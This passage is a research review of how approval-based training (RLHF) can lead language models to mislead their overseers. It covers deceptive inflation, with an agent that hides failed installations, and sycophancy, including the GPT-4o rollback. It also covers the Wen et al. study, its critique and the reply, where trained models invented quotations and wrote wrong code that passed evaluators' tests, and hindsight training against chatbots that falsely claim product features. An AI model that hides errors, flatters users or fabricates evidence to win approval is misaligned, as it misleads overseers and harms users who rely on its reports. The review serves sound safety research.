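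Lang and colleagues developed a theory of the second problem for raters who lack information rather than time or skill. In their model, an agent goes through a sequence of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation of those events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. She then judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief, G_obs(s). Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise G_obs instead of G.

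The rater can be wrong in either direction. Her *overestimation error* is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Her *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Lang and colleagues average both errors over everything an agent does, and define two failures relative to a reference agent:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent increases the rater's overestimation error and looks better as a result.
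- *Overjustification*: the agent reduces the rater's underestimation error, but its true performance gets worse.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends her entire weekly hour with her adviser proving how hard she worked, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

By their main theorem, an agent trained by RLHF must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best agent if the following conditions hold. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees. She must choose according to the standard formula, which gives a higher probability to the option that seems more valuable. Training must use unlimited comparisons and find the best-looking behaviour. The best-looking agent must not be truly optimal, and the truly best agent must not be among the best-looking.

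The difference between how good an agent looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Replacing the truly best agent with the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference grows. This means that overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers on a computer and may now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The drivers alone are worth 1 point, and with CUDA the total is 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4. The agent can also discard the installation's error messages, but a failure then brings the total to −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

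The rater sees only the log. If it confirms the drivers and does not mention CUDA, the agent either stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values the silent log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. That is better than the −4 she gives to a visible failure. The middle columns of this table compare the agent's options if CUDA installs successfully half the time. The last two columns compare them if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater, seeing a silent log, is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure.

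| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. This happens even though the rater already gives even odds that a silent log conceals a failure. With these values, hiding errors looks better to her than showing them unless she puts the chance of a concealed failure above 5 in 6. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on this example, and the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

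In the second case she is suspicious enough to prevent hiding, but now the agent should stop, and stopping looks terrible to her. RLHF teaches it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification. A written report could have the same fault if reading its proof of diligence took up the overseer's ten minutes and left her no time to consider the alternatives.

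The theorem does not establish how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour. It also assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, apparent and true value would be the same, because she would recognise a silent log as a failure. In another respect, the theory understates the overseer's problem. It assumes that observations depend only on what happened, and Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that tell people about their own results, as an agent does when it writes a report for an overseer.

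### Agreement in human ratings

The best-studied convincing error in trained systems is *sycophancy*, endorsing a user's views or flattering her when she is wrong. A sycophantic agent might detect that an overseer favours one supplier and write a report that supports her choice.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. These included the preference model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements. Training a model to score well with that preference model could therefore lead it to sometimes sacrifice truthfulness for agreement.

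More recent measurements complicate this account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to measure how much more often raters in three large collections of human ratings preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The grader matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of test items.

| Ratings | Who gave them | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
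|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it is harmless, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They also point out that a model trained mostly on valid claims might still learn that agreement is generally rewarded.

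The last column suggests that paid annotators and ordinary users differ. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they clearly preferred to hear that they were right, while the paid groups showed little preference either way. The gap in Chatbot Arena grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

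Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions produce more sycophantic rewards than independent labellers, because the askers share the misconceptions in their questions. That would fit these results, but the collections also differ in their questions, instructions and models, and the overall gap is larger for the crowdworkers than for the website's users, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the conjecture is right, training on an overseer's ratings of reports about her own projects would be riskier than training on a stranger's ratings of them.

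Ratings also can't explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from before any assistant training to final release. It put a wrong suggestion before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the suggestion moved the model's probabilities. Every model already deferred to wrong suggestions before assistant training, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. This is unsurprising because the models were trained to predict human text, where professors are right more often than unreliable sources.

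A second behaviour did come from later training. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," models without assistant training mostly kept their answer, while every assistant-trained version dropped it more often. Some of these versions had learned only from example answers and not yet from preferences. Approval training therefore cannot be the only cause, unless the example answers came from models trained on ratings. The tested models are small and date from 2024, so larger, newer models may behave differently.

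### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

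OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment, and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The case therefore supports the claim that ordinary users' approval can push a model towards agreement, but does not show how much the ratings reward contributed.

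OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. Before launch, the company gave the model to a small number of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. Since the model's training had included user approval, a test of user approval was unlikely to reveal the problem. A developer that uses overseers' ratings to train a model to write reports would have the same problem if it tested the model by asking overseers whether the reports satisfied them.

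### Training for persuasion

If people give higher marks to reports that convince them, rewarding approval partly rewards persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion as an explicit goal. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and stated before and after how far they agreed with the position the model argued for.

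The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open Llama models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Both effects were statistically clear but modest, as one might expect when the method only selects among replies and doesn't retrain the model that writes them.

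Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had the opposite result. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, while persuasion did not improve significantly.

Models persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. Telling one model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims but not its persuasiveness, so the falsehoods themselves do not seem to have made models more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to make more claims runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones, which impress readers just as much if they can't check them.

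Accuracy fell much further between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI did not disclose how it had changed the model's training, so outsiders cannot tell whether user ratings played a part.

The experiment rewarded predicted changes of opinion, not approval, and it concerned politics, where participants could hardly verify claims during conversations that averaged nine minutes. It bears most directly on a third reward a developer might use, given whenever the overseer accepts the agent's recommendation. This would reward persuasion whether or not the recommendation is right. But the finding about claims applies to approval too. A reward can produce more false statements without favouring them if it favours something else, such as an impressive quantity of evidence,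 and does not penalise the errors that come with it.

### The defence of approval training

These failures depend on what raters know and what the rating measures, and developers can change both. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, most of the reward scores favoured correcting the user, so optimising them helped more often than it hurt.

**Better-informed raters.** In theory, if raters observe everything that happened and choose according to its value, enough comparisons determine the right behaviour. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings of partial information with a few expensive ratings of the full record. Where raters can't see everything, a developer could also model what they believe and correct for it. In simulations, this produced the behaviour that was actually best in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. It did not help in the first CUDA case, because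 raters' choices there could not reveal how much they minded hidden errors. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which no developer knows precisely. For human raters, the almost neutral ratings in Community Alignment are encouraging, though that project differed from the others in more than how well informed its annotators were.

A developer can write criteria that tell raters, or a language model that replaces them, to reward correction over agreement. The evidence that this works is mixed, because criteria can also introduce a bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an automated judge reward a small model for values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to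 have this effect, and values chosen at random shifted the model in either direction. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but the company had no pre-launch test to check that the update followed them.

A more targeted approach is to penalise answers that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting the right amount from the reward for such answers stops training from increasing them, while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the invented example above, the right amount is 1 point, the advantage that the convincing report had. Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false, and training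 may favour wording that the detector misses.

**AI assistance for raters.** An AI assistant could list the commands an agent ran, or answer a rater's questions about what the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues think this could bring raters closer to full observation, but getting a model to reliably reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem. In the user studies, explanations from an AI often made people agree with it whether it was right or wrong, which is another reason for caution. Pointing a rater to something she can check, such as the line where an installation failed, seems more promising than giving her a verdict.

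When a program sets the reward by running the code or checking the proof, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the answer. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the checker is faulty, and developers can fix it without changing human tastes. OpenAI lists both correctness and whether users like the answers among the things it considers when choosing rewards.

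This may be the strongest defence where it applies, but it mainly improves the recommendation. An agent that is right 99% of the time instead of 90% gives its overseer a tenth as many errors to catch. But if approval still determines how the agent explains itself, its reports may make the remaining errors just as convincing as before.

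## The experiment on misled evaluators and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, used about 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether training for approval makes a model's errors more convincing. They concluded that a standard RLHF procedure had made their models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Other researchers later reran part of the experiment and argued that faults in the training setup caused much of the result.

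### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answers. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

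Since Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were correct, they could compare true correctness with both human judgement and the *proxy*, the automatic stand-in for human judgement used in training. For the questions, they trained two reward models as proxies. They trained the *task-specific* model on data from an earlier study of debate, in which people judged arguments about QuALITY passages. They trained the *general* model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own requests.

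The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they noticed that evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. However, the reward only simulates approval, because it included no human ratings.

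Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both open models with 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. They compared each model before and after the reinforcement learning.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer to each question was right. They could consult the passage, but a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which version of the model had written an output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. The researchers had started with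 45 freelancers and 20 students and dismissed those who were careless or simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than average.

Each evaluator stated her confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the rate could not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

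### More approval and more mistakes

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

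Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report two of the increases in the false positive rate, 24.1 percentage points on questions and 18.3 on programs. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Evaluators' sensitivity, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell, so greater leniency alone does not explain the higher approval. About half the answers were right both before and after training. If evaluators had become equally lenient towards right and wrong answers, the extra right answers they accepted would have offset the extra wrong ones, and their error rate would have stayed about the same. Instead, it rose by 16 points with one reward model and 7 with the other.

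Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or reduced effort could explain the increase in errors. Most evaluators made more errors with the trained model, and the average increase was statistically significant in all three settings (p = 0.003 for each set of questions and 0.049 for programs). Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions with both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

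Training also changed how sure people were when they were wrong. More of them accepted wrong answers to the questions with 100% confidence, and more accepted wrong code with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a difficult program. These figures are rough because the payment scheme for programs deliberately discouraged people from answering 50%, so it was not a proper scoring rule.

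### How the errors became convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained model did so more convincingly. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real lines that seemed to support a wrong answer. This kind of misleading evidence is harder to catch, because an evaluator who checks the passage will find the lines there.

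Before training, the model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning became subtler.

The original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although training had not included those tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

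The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's version passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the mistake in the original model's program because it was in a short, separate function. The trained model's program used convoluted nested loops, so evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

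Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors automatically using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, a probe had detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, scoring a flawed program higher than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with the two easiest tests, a similar probe did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that become convincing as a side effect of training.

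### When the reward was true correctness

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then evaluated 160 of the original 250 cases. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the proxies. This suggests that the models had learned to mislead from training on the proxies rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

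However, the explanations did not become more useful. Training did not reward the question-answering model for improving its arguments, and evaluators often found them so unconvincing that they chose "not sure". On programs, where evaluators could check the code itself, they became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the code was correct.

This reward scores only the recommendation, not what the reader does with it, so it is not a decision reward. It removed the incentive to persuade people of wrong answers but did not add an incentive to help them recognise right ones. An overseer may well reject a correct recommendation if its explanation is useless.

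### Missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenged the experiment. Chandna and colleagues had planned to extend the study. When they ran the published code on the questions with the general reward model, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues supplied already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

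They searched the code for a reason and found two problems. First, the reward models never received the passage. Their inputs were the question, the two possible answers and the argument being scored, so the scores could reflect whether the argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs without the passage, but the paper does not explain the omission.

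Second, the model in training received only a small part of each passage, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a more capable model, whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and GPT-4o judged it insufficient in about 86–88% of cases. A model that guessed in these cases and answered all the other questions correctly would be right only about 56% of the time. Accuracy could therefore hardly have risen much, whichever reward the researchers used.

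Chandna and colleagues argue that this setup left the model little to learn except persuasion, because it usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised one. This undermines a central claim of the original paper, that the misleading behaviour arose from standard, innocuous practices. Wen and colleagues had called the behaviour *U-Sophistry*, with the U standing for "unintended", to distinguish it from that in earlier experiments, where researchers prompted or trained models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues reply that no competent developer would withhold the text from both the model and its judge, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

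They agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products. But they doubt that this study shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

### What the reruns establish

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on questions with the general reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the model and its judge. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts and told the model to reason before giving its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. (Their training curves give slightly different figures, 36% and 70%.)

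Because several things had changed at once, they also ran an *ablation*, in which they withheld the text again but kept the new model and prompts. They looked for *reward hacking*, which generally means earning more reward without doing the intended task better. They defined it more narrowly, as reward going up while accuracy goes down.

| | Text withheld | Full passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rose, accuracy fell from about 52% to 50% | Not run |
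| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stayed near chance, no reward hacking | Reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that access to the passages made a large difference to accuracy. It does not show that withholding them caused the reward hacking, because the new model showed no hacking even when the text was withheld. In the left column, the text was withheld both times but the model and the prompts changed, so one or both of those changes must have removed the hacking, unless the difference was due to chance.

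Chandna and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. Withholding the text was not enough to produce the hacking, though it may have been necessary. A researcher could test that by giving the original model full passages with the original prompts. Llama 2 could not read most of the passages whole, so the test would have to use the shorter ones.

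They acknowledge they did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, since it disappeared with a newer model or more realistic prompts. That is a good reason not to assume the effect is general, but it is a different objection from the one about missing text.

The new prompts may also have kept the model from inventing evidence, one of its main tactics in the original study. They describe a fact checker that marks each quotation matching the passage word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust any others. If this check also ran when the passage was withheld from the reward model, the reward model could still have penalised invented quotations, which might explain part of the difference.

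The dispute also depends on the critics' narrow definition of reward hacking. Wen and colleagues worried about models that become more convincing without becoming more correct. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, that would fit their concern but not the critics' definition.

### What the critics did not test

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They reason that a model has to fool the reward model before it can learn to fool people, so if the first effect disappears, the second should too. This is plausible when accuracy and reward rise together, but a model that is right 72% of the time still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and the false positive rate depends only on how people judge those wrong answers. Training could make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors more convincing, and nobody has tested this by showing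 the rerun models' wrong answers to human evaluators.

They did not rerun the task-specific reward model either, though it also lacked the passages and they expect it to have the same problem. Computing time was one constraint, since each run with full passages occupied eight powerful processors for about three days and the team could only do one run at a time.

The critique is weakest on programming. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But they did not retrain the model without these limits. In the December 2025 version of the critique, they said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

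The appendix on true correctness gives another reason for doubt. If those models worked under the same length limits, which the paper does not state, then the limits alone did not make people accept many more wrong programs, and the reward must have contributed. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the results on questions, though the programming result comes from 10 evaluators and a reward that simulates people who test code but do not read it.

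### The reply

Wen and colleagues responded in the December 2025 version. They described the study as a *model organism*, meaning a deliberately simplified case that researchers create to study a problem. They said they had intended the reward models to have flaws, but had not intended human evaluators to be deceived. They had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They regard intention as a matter of degree and stand by the word "unintended".

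They also defended the missing passages as realistic, because human judges with limited time cannot check a long article for every argument they read, and a reward model without the article simulates this limitation. They defended the shortened text given to the model in training by pointing out that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to accept this.

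The defence of the reward model has some merit, because an overseer often has to judge a report without seeing the evidence behind it. Lang and colleagues' theory of partly informed raters addresses this situation. Wen and colleagues noted that human judges in a previous study of the same reading task had not seen the whole passage either. But the comparison is imperfect because, as Chandna and colleagues answer, those judges had help that this reward model lacked, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

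The defence of the shortened text is weaker. In real oversight, the agent usually knows more than the overseer, but in this experiment the agent had read about a tenth of the passage, while the human evaluators could search all of it. An experiment meant to imitate a well-informed agent and a hurried overseer should limit only what the overseer knows. Even if shortening inputs is common, the paper should have reported that its model could not find the answer to most of the questions.

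The reply also does not fit well with the original paper, which presented its procedure as standard and contrasted it with experiments that use brittle rewards. A reader would not have guessed that the flaws were deliberate.

### Later experiments

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human evaluation. Several later experiments, mostly using AI judges, are relevant to parts of the dispute.

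In the experiments with the clearest results, the judge had all the information but not enough skill. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model read each problem and the visible solution, and its verdict supplied the reward. The trained model's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, then fell while its reward continued to rise and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. This failure can therefore occur even when no facts are withheld from the judge. The experiment also suggests that approval training can help a model at first and harm it later, so a study's conclusion may depend on when the training stops.

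*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar late collapse in a model trained on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the model learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Adding the true answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. If this also holds for human approval, a developer could reduce the danger by checking a small share of cases thoroughly.

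The evidence on programs is less alarming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on a weak set of tests, which some wrong programs pass, with training on a stronger set. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward levelled off within the first few training steps. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong program before training, so training apparently selected existing errors rather than teaching new ways to exploit the tests. This is some evidence against the idea that rewarding programs for passing a few easy tests will steadily produce more deceptive code. But the experiment measured which programs passed the tests, while Wen and colleagues measured which programs people accepted, and a wrong program can become harder for people to read without passing any more tests.

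*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to the original concern about explanations. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a marketplace test set, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims, and literally true but misleading statements. Wen and colleagues warned about this combination of higher ratings and more misleading answers, although a count of misleading phrases does not measure how many readers reached the wrong decision.

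### How much of the original finding holds

The critique does not undermine the human measurements, which showed that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, under blind conditions and with real money at stake. The dispute is about what caused this and how often it would happen elsewhere.

On the questions, the reward models could not check any argument against its passage, yet the models trained with them persuaded evaluators who had the passage. Training a model for approval given without access to the facts can therefore make it persuasive even to people who have the facts but lack the time to use them. A developer would recreate those conditions by asking labellers to rate an agent's reports without showing them the agent's work.

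The study does not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It used small models from 2023, two kinds of task and rewards that were unusually easy to exploit. In the one attempt to repair the training on questions, the model became much more accurate. The rates in the table above are best read as results for these models and evaluators, not as estimates for a commercial assistant.

Researchers could next show evaluators wrong answers from the Llama 3.1 models in the reruns, both those with access to the passages and those without, and give each evaluator three minutes. If the false positive rate still rose after training on full passages, the original warning would apply even to models that RLHF makes more accurate. If it rose only when the passages were missing, giving raters and models the relevant evidence might prevent much of the problem.

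## Collecting ratings after the outcome is known

A person who can't check advice when she reads it may still find out it was bad after acting on it. A shopper can't tell whether a chatbot is right that a television has 8K resolution, but she will know when she plugs it in. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping RLHF's ratings but collecting them at this later point. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because a language model simulates the outcomes during training. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people make harmful mistakes just to collect training data is hard to justify.

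### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a reader makes decision d after reading report z. The benefit to her, U(s, d), depends on her decision and on the state of the world s, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues distinguish two averages of this benefit:

foresight value = E[ U(s, d) ], where s follows the reader's beliefs after reading z

hindsight value = E[ U(s, d) ], where s follows a world model that has not seen z

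A world model is a model that predicts how things will turn out. In these experiments it is a language model.

The report can raise the foresight value by improving the reader's decision or by making her more optimistic about it, but it can change the hindsight value only by changing what she does. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution and the shopper believes it, she expects to be happy with her purchase and rates the advice highly. The hindsight value is low because she ends up with the wrong television.

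Lang and colleagues studied raters who misjudge what an agent has already done. The raters discussed here mispredict what will happen to them next, and they can do so even if they saw everything the agent did.

### Training on simulated consequences

The training data come from simulated customers who consult a chatbot in an online shop:

1. The customer says what she needs, and the chatbot, which can see the product details, advises her.
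2. She reasons step by step, then picks one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The world model generates the result, such as whether her purchase has the feature she needed.
4. She compares this experience with one at a second shop, whose chatbot gave different advice, and chooses the better service.
5. The chatbot trains on 10,000 such choices.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on *immediate ratings*, which skip step 3. They call this version RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), although a language model played the customer in both versions. That model, the open Llama-3.1-70B, also served as the world model. It has 70 billion parameters, while the chatbots had 7 or 8 billion.

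The researchers checked the simulated customer against real people by showing each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts. Simulated people can also be poor substitutes in other settings. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students barely responded to the content of the feedback they received.

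### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues built three tasks: choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each option has a price and eight features, and the chatbot's information lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement. Her utility is

- 0 if she chooses nothing,
- −1 if her choice does not meet the requirement,
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid.

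In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions available had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its listing did not give a resolution. Buying the $1,438 set earned a score of 1, and buying the $1,860 set earned 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the cheapest set had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings directed her to the $1,438 set.

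The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the shopping task after reinforcement learning with a reward model. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

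Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose almost to its maximum during training while utility fell. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. If no customer had bought anything, the average would have been 0. The rating instructions reserved the top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but this did not help because customers could not see which claims were accurate.

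The harm from immediate ratings was smaller, though still large, with direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preferred answers without a separate reward model. With this method, utility fell to −0.51 with immediate ratings and reached 0.18 with hindsight ratings. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight ratings raised utility.

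*Machine Bullshit*, a later paper by largely the same group, examined what the chatbots trained on immediate ratings had learned to say. When a product's listing did not specify the feature a customer wanted, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the listing showed that the feature was absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

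Literally true but misleading statements also became more harmful. After controlling for other kinds of misleading language, such a statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 after. The main experiments compare models before and after training on immediate ratings, so they do not show whether hindsight ratings would prevent this.

Hindsight training on the shopping task seems to have made the 8-billion-parameter chatbot slightly more truthful on other tasks. Its average score on a set of tests for invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

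### Two ratings from the same people

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots with 200 people, using 10 shopping scenarios. For each scenario, 10 people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 10 used the one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about the price, and received replies the chatbot had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

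| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, about a third of the standard error of that difference. The slightly higher rating went to the chatbot whose users did worse than if they had bought nothing. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

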